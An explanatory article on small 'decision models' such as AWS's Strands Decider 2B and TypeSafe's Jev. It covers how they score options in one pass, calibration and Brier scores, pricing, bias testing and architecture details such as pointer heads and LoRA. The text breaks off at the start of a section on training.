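# Strands Decider 2B, the open-source decision model from Amazon Web Services

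## What AWS released and what a decision model does

Strands Decider 2B is a small AI model from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A developer gives it a text and a list of possible answers, and it returns a probability for each answer. It does not generate text. AWS released it on 1 October 2026, about two weeks after the start-up TypeSafe drew attention to this kind of model with a product named Jev. People in the field call such a model a "decision model" or a "System One" model, after the psychologists' label for fast, instinctive thinking. "Decision model" also has an older meaning in business-rule software, where it refers to a set of fixed rules that always gives the same output for the same input. *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures* (Porcelli, 2026) still uses the term in that sense.

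### The release

In the launch post, *Introducing Strands Decider 2B*, Nonato de Paula (2026) describes the model as small and open source and recommends it for quick experiments and local development. It comes from Strands Labs, the part of AWS that publishes experimental open-source work on AI agents. "2B" stands for two billion parameters, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Qatar Living's *Amazon launches open-source AI model designed to make fast decisions* (2026) puts the count closer to 1.9 billion and gives a median response time of about 115 milliseconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020. The model also runs on Macs with Apple's own chips and on ordinary processors. Wheatley (2026) reported on the day of the release, in *AWS debuts Strands Decider 2B, a first lightweight decision model*, that developers can run it on a laptop or in a public cloud.

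AWS released at least the model's weights and the software that runs them. A week after the launch, an AWS user group in Tokyo held a hands-on session on the model. tsukamoto's notes on the session, *Strands Deciderハンズオン！ イベントメモ*, describe installing a Python package called strands-decider, putting questions to the model from the command line, and then starting it as a server that other programs can query. Running the model this way requires the weights. One speaker at the session thought the main attraction for a company was that its data never leaves its own machines, whereas Jev runs on TypeSafe's servers in the United States.

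AWS and the trade press call Strands Decider 2B "open source", but under a strict definition "open weights" is the safer description of what AWS announced on launch day. *The Small Model Landscape*, a course chapter on small models, calls a model "open-weight" if anyone can download, run and fine-tune the trained weights, and reserves "open source" for models whose training data and code are also public. AWS certainly released the weights and the software to run them, but Qatar Living's report of the launch mentions neither training data nor training code.

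For a company that wants to build on the model, the licence matters more than the "open-source" label. Faisal (2026) reports in *AWS Ships Strands Decider v2* that AWS released version 2 on 23 November under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification. That licence covers the later models but may not apply to the October one, so anyone who wants to put the 2B model into a product should read the licence in the copy they download.

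### Why agents make so many small decisions

A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred runs.

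An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools, such as a web search, a database or a calendar. In each round, the model's output determines which tool the program calls and with what input. The program then adds the tool's result to the model's context, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. The "Strands" in the decision model's name comes from Strands Agents, AWS's toolkit for building agents.

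In older agent software, programmers specified most of what the agent did at each step. AWS's *Strands Agents and the Model-Driven Approach* describes developers writing elaborate decision trees for cases such as a failed call to an outside service, and recommends letting the language model decide what to do instead. This made agents easier to build, but a branch in the program that once took one line of code now requires a call to a large model.

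Most of these decisions are small. Faisal gives three examples: which tool to call, which queue a ticket belongs in, and whether a request needs a big model or a small one. Qatar Living adds checking whether an action the agent proposes meets certain requirements, scoring outputs, and applying safety or policy labels. Papp (2026) points out in *A New Type Of LLM On The Block* that people routinely give such sorting jobs to models made to write, though none of these jobs requires long text. Marc Brooker, the Amazon engineer who built the first version of Strands Decider, says the idea came partly from AWS customers whose agents did not always need a full language model, or its cost.

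In an example from the Tokyo session, a user tells an agent "tell me the weather" without naming a city. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, guesses a city and is about to call the weather tool. Before the call runs, Strands Decider answers two yes/no questions about it. Based on the answers, the program blocks the call and has the agent ask the user which city they meant. tsukamoto also records a nickname for the model, "a very flexible if statement", after the line of code that sends a program down one branch or another. The nickname fits because the model only supplies the condition, and ordinary code carries out the action.

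### One ticket, three questions

Suppose a company receives this support ticket: "You charged me twice for October, nobody has answered my two emails, and I need the refund by Friday." The ticket is the *state*, the text or record that the decision is about. A state can be almost anything in writing. *One day, one feature* (k33g, 2026) uses a Dungeons & Dragons wizard who faces a werewolf with five hit points left, and the possible answers are spells.

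Developers can put three types of question to a decision model. At the Tokyo session the participants tried all three on a single message, asking for the responsible team, the urgency and the degree of irritation, and Snowflake, a data company with a decision model of its own, uses nearly the same trio in its documentation. For the ticket above the exchange might look like this, with invented numbers:

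| Question | Type | Possible answers | Probabilities returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle the ticket? | choice | billing; technical support; sales | 0.90; 0.06; 0.04 |
| How frustrated is the customer? | score | 0 calm; 1 annoyed; 2 furious | 0.10; 0.65; 0.25 |
| The ticket is urgent. | noul | true | 0.80 |

A *choice* question asks for one option from an unordered list. A *score* question asks for a level on an ordered scale, so a program can also average the levels: 0 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.65 + 2 × 0.25 gives a frustration of 1.15, slightly worse than annoyed. A *noul* question asks how probable it is that a single statement is true. The company's own code then sends the ticket to billing and, if the developer has set the urgency threshold at 0.75, moves it up the queue. Amazon does something like this in one of its internal ticketing systems, according to Strands Agents' *Amazon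 saves millions by replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Strands Decider* (2026).

The probabilities in a choice question add up to one even when no option fits. If a customer writes in about a lost parcel and the only options are billing, technical support and sales, the model still divides all the probability among those three, and one of them still ranks highest. Adding an option for cases where none of the others fit solves this. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions* gives an example in which the model has to choose a tool for a request, and the last option is "none", described as the case where nothing listed can do the job.

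Some decision models return one more number, and it is easy to misread. Snowflake's documentation shows a model sorting a document into invoice, contract or receipt. The response gives "invoice" a probability of 0.996 and also reports a "confidence" of 0.976. Snowflake explains that the probability belongs to the chosen option while the confidence reflects the spread over all three, and warns against swapping one for the other. It does not give a formula there, but the published figures fit a standard one:

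confidence = 1 − H / ln *k*

Here *k* is the number of options and H is the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is. H is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign changed. For the invoice, H is 0.0262 and ln 3 is 1.0986, which gives 0.976.

The gap between probability and confidence is small for the invoice but large for less clear-cut cases. With a probability of 0.90 for billing, the same formula gives the invented ticket a confidence of only 0.64. A developer who meant to automate everything with a probability above 0.85, but mistakenly compared the confidence with that threshold, would send this ticket to a person unnecessarily.

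### One pass instead of many

An ordinary language model can answer the same questions. It is usually told to reply in JSON, a format of field names and values that a program can parse. The model processes the whole prompt in one forward pass (one run of the input through the network), then needs another pass for every token it writes, including brackets and quotation marks. In *Build your own decision model*, Tahir (2026) gives an example in which a short JSON answer takes 11 passes, not accounting for the techniques engineers use to speed this up.

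A decision model needs only one pass, because the possible answers are known beforehand and a single pass can score them all. A language model's first pass processes the entire ticket and each later pass adds only one token, so going from eleven passes to one reduces computation by less than a factor of eleven. The reduction is modest when the ticket is long and the answer is short. It is very large when the language model would otherwise write paragraphs of reasoning before answering.

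An ordinary language model can be made to choose between options in a similar way. Tahir takes Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, labels the options A to E, blocks every other token and picks the most probable letter. For Strands Decider, AWS replaced the part of the model that predicts the next word with one that scores the supplied options. When the participants in Tokyo ran it as a server, it reported one output token per answer, which tsukamoto attributes to the single calculation.

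Wheatley points out that a decision model doesn't write text and so gives no explanation for its answers, and says this is why the confidence scores matter so much. A user deciding whether to trust "billing, 0.90" has only the 0.90 to go on. Answering in a single pass also leaves little room to work through a problem, which a language model can do by writing at length before it answers. Snowflake therefore tells its customers to use a general-purpose model for complex reasoning, summaries and written replies, and to keep the decision model for picking, rating and judging true or false.

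### When 0.8 means 0.8

A user who gets only a number needs it to be accurate, but some easy ways of producing one are unreliable. One is to ask a language model to write a confidence score for its answer. *kev* (2026), an introduction to an open imitation of Jev, explains that the model produces the characters "0.9" because they are likely at that point in the text, and that this likelihood is a different quantity from the chance that the answer is correct. Another way, used in Tahir's home-made version, is to read the probabilities of the letters A to E directly from the network. Tahir warns that without further training these probabilities also mostly reflect which token is likely to come next.

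A decision model's probabilities should have good *calibration*, meaning that they match how often its answers are right. Of 100 answers given a probability of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident, and a company that relies on the 0.8 will make twice as many mistakes as it planned for. With good calibration, a company that routes a thousand tickets at a probability of 0.95 can expect about fifty to be misrouted. It can then decide whether fifty is tolerable or whether to pass the less certain tickets to a person or a larger model.

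Calibration alone does not make a model useful. Imagine that half of all tickets are urgent and that a model returns 0.5 for every one of them. It is perfectly calibrated and it tells nobody anything. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, penalises this failing as well as overconfidence. For yes/no questions it is

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

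where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better. The ticket above got 0.80 for "urgent". If it was urgent, the forecast costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it was not, (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Being fairly sure and wrong costs sixteen times as much as being fairly sure and right.

A model that always returns 0.5 has an average Brier score of 0.25. Suppose another model returns 0.8 for half of the tickets and 0.2 for the other half, and is well calibrated in both groups. Four in five of its forecasts score 0.04 and one in five scores 0.64, which averages to 0.16. If the same model exaggerated and returned 0.99 and 0.01 instead, its average would worsen to about 0.196, although it would sort the tickets exactly as well as before. A count of correct answers would be the same in both cases, so it would not reveal the overconfidence. For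 questions with more than two options, some tests add up the squared gaps for all the options and others average them, so Brier scores from different tests are comparable only if the tests use the same method.

Good calibration on one body of text doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. A participant in the Tokyo session asked Strands Decider the same question in English and Japanese and got different numbers, and people there suspected that the model works better in English. This is only one anecdote, with no count of right and wrong answers. But a company with Japanese tickets would do well to collect a few hundred of them with known correct answers and check how often answers the model scores at 0.8 are right before using the scores to make decisions.

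## Jev, the model that started the class

TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco start-up, introduced Jev on 15 September 2026 after two years of work in secret. The venture firm DCVC led a $40 million seed round the same day, according to Constantin's *The fastest-adopted model on Vercel this year cannot write a word* (2026). Jev spread faster than any earlier model on Vercel, a hosting company whose gateway connects developers to AI models from many suppliers, reaching 13% of its paying teams within 24 hours. In October TypeSafe raised another $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI员工做出不会聊天的AI！刚融8.7亿美元，上线两周老东家就跟了* (2026). Microsoft and other large companies soon released their own decision models, as Smith reported in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (2026).

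TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, had worked at OpenAI on the instruction-following research behind ChatGPT. In the launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), he asks why models that have been superb at chat for years have automated so little. He argues that chat models produce text for people, while a program needs a value it can use directly. Chat models also give no reliable sign of when they are wrong.

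TypeSafe named the model after William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who published a book on coal in 1865. Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because cheaper steam power would find new uses. Fix (2024), in *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox*, writes that a driver who buys a car that is twice as efficient should use half as much petrol, yet societies tend to consume more of a resource as technology gets more efficient. TypeSafe is betting that the same will happen with decisions. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Jev AI*, suggests that what becomes worth automating at Jev's price may matter more than what Jev can do.

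### What TypeSafe disclosed

Almeida's post lists three ingredients: a new model architecture, a "parallel sampler" that produces all the answers at once, and a training method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD). Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. Developers of chat models often reward answers that human raters prefer. Almeida argued in an interview, 虎嗅网's *对话Jev创始人* (2026), that this trains a model to say what people most like to hear and ruins its probabilities. RLCD is supposed to reward accurate probabilities instead.

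The Brier score shows how a reward can do that. Suppose a certain kind of statement is true 70% of the time. A model that always answers *p* then has an expected score of 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, at *p* = 0.7. Whatever reward TypeSafe uses, Almeida conceded in the interview that Jev's calibration still has clear room for improvement.

According to Constantin, TypeSafe trains Jev entirely on synthetic data it generates itself. Almeida said in an interview that real requests cluster around a few popular uses, so training on them would fit the model to current software at the expense of future software. TypeSafe prefers to look for weak spots systematically and fix them.

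Outsiders can check little of this. TypeSafe published no model card (the usual summary of a model's training, uses and limits), no weights and no scores on public benchmarks, as Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) points out. TypeSafe did publish its own comparison on four business workflows, in which Jev tied with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at about a three-hundredth of the cost. But TypeSafe's team wrote the workflows, and the reference answers are the average of two other models' answers. The comparison therefore measures how often Jev's answers match those of the two models, which may be wrong.

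Outsiders also don't know whether TypeSafe trained Jev from scratch or started from someone else's model. In November, users of the forum Hacker News speculated that Jev runs on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Local Model Watch's *JevはQwen3.5-35B-A3Bか？* (2026) covers the discussion and marks the claim as unconfirmed.

### One request, field by field

A request to Jev contains one state and any number of questions about it, up to the size limit. Parikh (2026), in *To Make, or to Buy*, prints a real one with a single score question about a restaurant review:

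| Part | Field | Content | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | model | typesafe/jev-1.13 | chooses the version |
| Request | state | "Some damn good curly fries - seasoning was something." | holds the text to judge |
| Request | type | score | asks for a place on an ordered scale |
| Request | instructions | "How enthusiastic is the reviewer?" | poses the question |
| Request | criteria | Lukewarm; Happy; Thrilled | lists the levels, lowest first |
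| Response | model | typesafe/jev-1.13-20260917 | identifies the exact version that ran |
| Response | legend | 0, 1 and 2, with their labels | numbers the levels |
| Response | probabilities | 0; 0.51; 0.49 | gives one probability per level |
| Response | score | 1.48 | averages the levels, weighted by probability |
| Response | confidence | 0.27 | summarises how decisive the answer is |

The request also includes a name for the question, here "answer", and the response lists the result under that name. The rounded probabilities give an average of 1.49, close to the reported 1.48. The confidence is low because the probability is split almost evenly between "Happy" and "Thrilled".

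The entropy formula that fits Snowflake's confidence figures would give about 0.37 here, so Jev must calculate confidence differently on score questions. The formula does seem to fit Jev's choice questions. *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide, reproduces an example from TypeSafe's documentation in which a support ticket gets 0.840 for the technical team, 0.159 for billing and 0.001 for sales. The formula gives a confidence of 0.594, and Jev reported 0.596. A confidence threshold chosen for one question type, or for one supplier's model, may therefore not suit another.

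When a request contains several questions, Jev evaluates each one separately against the same state. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation says that extra questions barely change the response time. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows a recorded request about a coding agent told to fix a failing login test. The agent wants to run a command that would force its changes onto the project's main branch. Jev gave a probability of 0.23 that the task needs the command and 0.91 that the command could overwrite work other people rely on. Jev also had to choose between running the command, asking a person and blocking it, and gave "ask" 0.50 and "block" 0.49. That left only about 0.01 for running the command, which matters more to the developer than the small gap between the other two options.

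All four questions in that request (the fourth was about network access) took 0.42 seconds and 434 input tokens. No answer influences another, so the developer's code has to combine them. TypeSafe recommends narrow questions for the same reason. To rate a start-up's pitch, for example, a developer would ask separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then weight the three scores in code.

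Jev allows at most 255 options in a choice question, and the state and the longest question together must fit in 32,000 tokens. Botmonster Tech reports that customers can't fine-tune the model and that TypeSafe's documentation rules out using it for counting, arithmetic or comparing dates. A rule such as "refunds within 30 days of purchase" therefore belongs in ordinary code, with Jev judging only whether the customer is asking for a refund.

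Jev can't return an option that isn't on the list, so Almeida's claim that it can't hallucinate is true in that narrow sense. But it can still give a wrong option a high probability. Its confidence can also vary between identical requests. In *Stop asking the reasoning model to decide everything*, Daly sent the same request three times and got the same top answers each time, but the confidence in one answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.92. Daly's program sent anything below 0.8 for review, so the lowest of those three results only just avoided it.

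### What a decision costs

TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. Daly's 23 test calls used 24,800 tokens and cost about a tenth of a cent. Almeida admits that TypeSafe can't prove it isn't subsidising the price, though he expects the price to fall.

How much Jev saves depends heavily on the model it is compared with. TypeSafe advertises Jev as 40 to 400 times cheaper than frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones. Parikh compares it with GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, on 400,000 queries of 250 input tokens each. Jev would cost $4.20. GPT-5 nano would cost $13 if it wrote 50 tokens per answer, or $8.50 with discounts for repeated input. Jev is therefore two to three times cheaper, mostly because its output is free.

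Jevals ran Jev and six text-writing models on the same sets of decisions and found an even smaller price gap between Jev and the cheapest models. A thousand decisions cost between $0.029 and $0.043 with Jev and between $0.023 and $1.50 with the others, so at least one of the others could match or beat Jev on price. Jev's median response took 0.44 to 0.48 seconds, compared with 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for the rest. A company that uses a large reasoning model to sort its email could save a great deal by switching to Jev, but one that already uses a small, fast model would gain less, and the quality of the probabilities may matter more to it than the price.

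### The first week

Within five days, developers had created more than 3,000 GitHub projects exploring Jev, by Botmonster Tech's count. In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a popular blog on language models, recommends the model for anything a developer can express as classification, such as detecting spam, suggesting labels or setting priorities. He also tried it on search results. A cheap keyword search first finds 100 likely documents, then Jev scores each one for relevance to the query and the program reorders the list. At 300 tokens per document, the scoring would cost a little over a tenth of a cent.

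In *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, Copes (2026) planned to use Jev to sort sponsorship inquiries and to check shell commands before a coding agent runs them. Daly tested whether Jev could judge if a set of software tests covers the stated requirements. This check is usually too expensive to run after every change, but at Jev's price an agent could run it while there is still time to fix any gaps in coverage.

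Other projects were jokes, including jevchat, which turns Jev into a chatbot by repeatedly asking it which symbol should come next in the reply. Willison calls the result terrible. It works because choosing the next symbol from a list is a choice question, but it needs a separate call for every symbol, which cancels out Jev's speed.

Programmers also began to build open versions of Jev. Jared Palmer's Kev was available by 20 September, five days after Jev's launch. It is built on Qwen3.5 and comes in versions with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters. technews (2026), in *Qwen3.5の上に乗せた「小さな意思決定モデル」Kevが公開された*, reports that Palmer released the weights, training code and evaluation data. Kev accepts requests in TypeSafe's format, so a developer can use a program written for Jev with a copy of Kev running on a laptop.

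*kev* describes Kev's design, which is one way to answer many questions in a single pass. The software joins the document and all the questions into one sequence of tokens. A mask controls which tokens can influence which, so that the document affects every question but the questions don't affect one another. A small added layer then scores each question's options, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

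By Palmer's own figures, the largest Kev was 3.5 percentage points less accurate than Jev on one set of questions from sources absent from Kev's training data. This suggests that much of what Jev does requires no secret method, though it doesn't show how TypeSafe built Jev. Jev made decision models popular, but it had at least one forerunner. Daly describes Laya, an open decision model by the developer Nandakishor M that also returns typed answers without writing text. It grew out of research begun more than a year before Jev's launch. Daly gave Laya the same test requests and judged it clearly not ready for the work.

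### A number without a reason

Willison likes the model but is uncomfortable with how opaque it is. A developer can ask an ordinary language model to justify its decision, although the justification may not be accurate or useful. Jev returns only numbers, so if it marks an email as spam, the developer can't tell from the response whether the reason was the sender, a link or the wording. Willison wants concerns about bias "front and center" because a score based on prejudice looks the same as one based on relevant facts.

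Willison had Jev score every city in the San Francisco Bay Area on the question "Good city?", and Jev produced a complete ranking even though the question gave no criteria. Cupertino, the wealthy town where Apple has its headquarters, came top, and East Palo Alto, which is poorer than its neighbours and mostly Hispanic, came last. The ranking might reflect crime, schools, house prices, the residents' income or ethnicity, or just the way people write about the two places, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores. This was one informal test with a vague question, so it is weak evidence of how biased Jev is in general.

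A CV is full of similar cues, since names, addresses, schools and dates all correlate with ethnicity, class or age. Willison hopes nobody will use Jev to rank job applicants, because the number could conceal bias that is built into the model and hard to isolate by experiment. Someone may well try it, because *Jev 図解ガイド* lists prioritising candidates as a suitable ranking task, along with search results and recommendations.

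Willison's remedy is testing. Hundreds or even thousands of experimental prompts cost only a few cents, so developers can afford to study the model's behaviour from the outside. For example, an employer could take 1,000 CVs of about 1,000 tokens each, copy each one with only the name changed, and ask Jev the same question about all 2,000 for about eight cents.

The test would also detect small differences. Daly's repeated requests show that two scores can differ by 0.1 by chance, so a single pair of CVs proves nothing. Averaged over 1,000 pairs, random differences of that size shrink to about 0.003 (0.1 divided by the square root of 1,000), so a consistent gap of even 0.01 between two groups of names would stand out. This is better evidence than a language model's explanation of its own output, because it measures what changes the score.

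But the test covers only what the employer thought to vary. A model that passes with swapped names may still mark people down for a postcode or a gap in employment. If the employer does find a bias, it can't train the model to remove it, because TypeSafe keeps the weights and doesn't allow fine-tuning. It can only strip information from the CVs, reword the question or stop using the model, and it would have to repeat the test with each new version. Narrower questions help somewhat. "Has this person managed a team?" leaves less room for prejudice than "Is this a good candidate?", and the employer can then see from its code how much each answer counted.

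None of this gives a rejected applicant a reason for the decision. Large-scale testing answers most of Willison's objection for a spam filter or a ticket queue, where mistakes do little harm and a person can reverse them. It answers much less of the objection in hiring, because fairness on average is little help to an applicant whom the model scored unfairly.

### Is it only a classifier?

Some critics see Jev as ordinary text classification under a new name. Sorting items into categories has been part of machine learning for decades, as Hoeijmakers notes, and spam filters did it long before chatbots existed. Jevals largely accepts the description and calls what Jev does zero-shot classification, which means sorting items into categories without training examples of those categories.

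Jev differs from a traditional classifier in that the developer sets the categories in each request rather than before training. For a traditional classifier, a company collects examples, has people label them and trains a model with fixed categories. If the company later sets up a separate team for subscriptions, it has to label new tickets and train again. With Jev, the developer adds a line describing the new team to the request. The developer can also change the instructions or ask a new question with each request. In *Jev*, argyleink (2026) calls this "a fast path to machine learning" for people who once needed a lot of data and a custom model.

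Text-writing models already offered the same freedom, since a developer can list new categories in the prompt. Jev's advantages over them are its single pass, its low price and its probabilities, which TypeSafe trained to be calibrated. Each of these existed in some form before, and TypeSafe's contribution was to combine them in a product that a programmer can try in a few minutes.

Jevals rates the older method, a trained classifier, as the fastest of the three approaches, ahead of Jev and text-writing models. A company with stable categories and years of labelled tickets may have little reason to replace a classifier that works.

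## How Strands Decider 2B was built and trained

Marc Brooker, the AWS engineer who built the first version of Strands Decider, worked on cloud servers, storage and databases before moving to AI agents. In *Strands Decider: Why Not an Encoder?*, written the week after the release, Brooker (2026) describes himself as "very much not an expert model developer" and warns that his account is probably inaccurate in places. He could still build a working decision model because Alibaba had already done the expensive part, training a language model, and had published its weights. His design replaces that model's last layer and adapts the rest.

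On 28 September, less than two weeks after Jev's launch, Brooker published a post about building his own model. AWS released Strands Decider 2B three days later. Wheatley reports that AWS's Strands Labs team had been experimenting with decision models and saw structural weaknesses in Jev. The team believes that producing all the answers in parallel, as Jev does, causes problems on complex tasks.

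InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Strands Decider 2B and Strands Box for AI Agent Development* (2026) covers the model and Strands Box, a sandbox that controls what an agent can execute. The code for Strands Decider is on GitHub, and Brooker also published the code for a later experiment with other designs there. Outsiders can therefore follow at least some of the development, which they can't do with Jev.

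### The base model

The base model is Qwen3.5-2B. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 24 layers and a "hidden dimension" of 2,048. The network represents each input token as a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers, and revises that vector at every layer. The vector for the word "charged" in a support ticket starts out the same as in any other text. By the last layer, it also reflects information from the words before it, such as who charged whom.

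Strands Decider has no language-model head, the part a language model uses to write text. The head compares the final vector with every token in the vocabulary and gives each token a score. Qwen3.5-2B has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, so its head uses a table of 2,048 × 248,320 numbers, or about 509 million, which is more than a quarter of the model's parameters.

Removing the head saves very little time in a single pass. A text-writing model uses the head only once per pass, at the last position, while every input token goes through all 24 layers. For an input of 350 tokens, the head accounts for roughly a thousandth of the arithmetic. Most of the speed comes from stopping after one pass. The head is replaced because a developer wants a score for "billing" as an answer to a question, and the old head can only score it as the next word.

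Three of every four layers in Qwen3.5-2B are Gated DeltaNet layers, and the fourth uses ordinary attention. An attention layer compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. A Gated DeltaNet layer updates a fixed-size running summary with each token, so doubling the text only doubles the work. Brooker notes that these layers have a higher fixed overhead, which makes them more attractive for long inputs than for short ones.

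### How one pass covers every option

Qwen3.5-2B is a *causal* model, meaning that each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The order of the input therefore matters. Brooker asks, about a rival design, whether it is a weakness for a model to have access to the question while it processes the state. The remark implies that in Strands Decider the state comes first. For the support ticket about a double charge, a plain causal layout would look like this:

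| Part of the input | Content | What can influence its vectors |
|---|---|---|
| State | "You charged me twice for October..." | the state |
| Question | Which team should handle the ticket? | the state and the question |
| Options | billing; technical support; sales | the state, the question and any earlier options |

When the network reaches the end of the word "billing", it has processed the complaint, the question and the option. Its vector at that position can reflect how well the three fit together. The same is true for "technical support" and "sales" further along, so a single pass produces a usable vector for every option.

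Putting the state first also saves work when there are several questions. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives an example with three questions about a single complaint. The state's vectors don't depend on the question, so software can compute them once, store them and reuse them for all three. The disadvantage is that the model processes the message before the question, so the message's vectors must retain whatever a later question might need.

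The layout may also make the probabilities depend on the order of the options. "Sales" comes after "billing" in the input, so "billing" can affect the score for "sales". Software can prevent this by masking the options from one another, much as Kev, the open imitation of Jev, masks its questions. A developer can also check for the problem by shuffling the options and asking again.

BranchOne (Demir, 2026), a decision model built on a smaller Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, avoids the problem in another way. It processes each option in a separate sequence that repeats the state and the question, so the options can't affect one another's vectors. But the repetition adds a lot of computation. If the state has 300 tokens, the question 20 and each option 10, then three options take 350 tokens in a shared sequence and 990 in separate ones. With a hundred options, the totals are 1,320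 and 33,000, unless the software stores and reuses the part that all the sequences have in common. The shared layout is much more practical for an agent that has to choose among a hundred tools.

### The pointer head

The new layer that turns the options' vectors into scores is called the *pointer head*. The name comes from a 2015 network design that output a position in its input instead of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A decision model needs this kind of output because each request contains its own set of possible answers.

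A simple pointer head works as follows. Let **q** be the vector at the end of the question and **o**ᵢ the vector at the end of option *i*. The head multiplies each by a matrix of trained numbers, *A* for the question and *B* for the options, and then takes the dot product of the results:

score of option *i* = (*A***q**) · (*B***o**ᵢ)

The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. It is large when the lists point in a similar direction. Training adjusts *A* and *B* so that the dot product is large for the right option and not for the others.

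DoNews' *亚马逊开源Strands Decider 2B决策模型* (2026) gives Strands Decider's pointer head about 1.04 million parameters, which would make it about 500 times smaller than the head it replaces. The article is labelled as written by an AI model, and its response time for the RTX 3090 graphics card, 153 milliseconds, doesn't match the 115 milliseconds that Qatar Living reported, so its figures need checking. The parameter count is plausible, because *A* and *B* would have 2 × 2,048 × 256 = 1,048,576 parameters between them if each reduced a vector from 2,048 numbers to 256. Other designs would have the same total, so the count doesn't show that AWS used this one.

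A more traditional design trains a separate head for each task. Liquid AI's *Multi-head decision layer* describes a model with 350 million parameters that feeds 14 such heads in one pass, including one that sorts messages into 24 kinds of intent. The heads and adapters total only 22.9 megabytes, so adding a task takes very little storage. But each new task needs its own training, and changing the list of 24 intents requires retraining the head. A pointer head has no parameters tied to a particular answer, so it can score a new option without further training.

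These small heads can also be fragile. Liquid AI's heads were designed to take the average of all the tokens' vectors, but at one point the software mistakenly supplied the last token's vector instead. It didn't crash, but accuracy collapsed and the engineers had to retrain everything. The same risk exists in any design where a small head depends on vectors from a particular place in the text.

### From scores to probabilities

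The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A standard function called *softmax* converts them into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + ... + e^(*s*ₖ))

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of option *i*, *k* is the number of options and e is about 2.718. Suppose the pointer head gives the three teams scores of 2.1, 0.4 and −0.7:

| Option | Score *s* | e^*s* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
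| Billing | 2.1 | 8.17 | 0.80 |
| Technical support | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.15 |
| Sales | −0.7 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The middle column adds up to 10.15, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to all three would not change them, and a score of 2.1 doesn't by itself mean "fairly likely". Billing scores 1.7 points higher than technical support, which makes it e^1.7, or about 5.5, times as probable.

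This is also why a choice question always gets an answer. If all three teams got low scores for a ticket about a lost parcel, such as −6, −7 and −8, softmax would still turn those scores into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A *score* question can use the same calculation with the levels as its options. Suppose the levels "calm", "annoyed" and "furious" are numbered 0, 1 and 2. If they got −0.7, 2.1 and 0.4, their probabilities would be 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15, and the average level would be 1.10. But softmax doesn't take the order of the levels into account. A sarcastic message might get a probability of 0.5 for "calm" and 0.5 for "furious", which would average to 1, the number for "annoyed". A developer who looked only at the average would miss that the model had given "annoyed" a probability of zero.

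For a *noul* question, the options can simply be "true" and "false". Parikh mentions a theory that the odd name comes from the Bernoulli trial, the statisticians' term for an experiment with two possible outcomes. With two options, softmax reduces to

*p*(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_true − *s*_false))

so a lead of 1.4 for "true" gives a probability of 0.80. Separate noul questions are another way to deal with the lost parcel. Asked whether the ticket concerns billing, whether it concerns a technical fault and whether it concerns sales, a good model can give all three statements a low probability, because the answers don't have to add up to one. The cost is three questions instead of one.

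### Adapting the rest of the network with LoRA

A new pointer head starts with random numbers, so its scores are useless until it is trained. According to DoNews, AWS also fine-tuned the layers underneath the head, using a method called LoRA with a rank of 16. Training the head alone might not be enough, because Alibaba trained those layers to predict text, and the vector at the end of "billing" may not contain the necessary information in a form the head can easily use.

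LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Take a weight matrix *W* with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. LoRA replaces it with

*W*′ = *W* + *UV*

where *U* has 2,048 rows and 16 columns, and *V* has 16 rows and 2,048 columns. (Most versions also multiply the correction by a fixed scaling factor.) The original matrix contains 4,194,304 numbers, while *U* and *V* together contain 65,536, or one sixty-fourth as many. Even ten such corrections in each of the 24 layers would add fewer than 16 million trained numbers, under 1% of the model.

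The rank of 16 limits what the correction can do. *V* reduces each vector of 2,048 numbers to 16, and *U* expands those 16 back to 2,048, so the correction can respond to at most 16 independent features of the vector at that point in the network. This is often enough to redirect abilities the model already has, but it leaves little room to build new ones.

*U* usually starts as all zeros, so the network at first behaves exactly as the original did. After training, the developer can add *UV* to *W* once and store the result, so the finished model runs no slower than the original. Training needs much less memory than adjusting two billion weights would, because the software tracks changes to only a few million numbers. A single engineer with one good graphics card can therefore do this kind of project.

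### Training the probabilities

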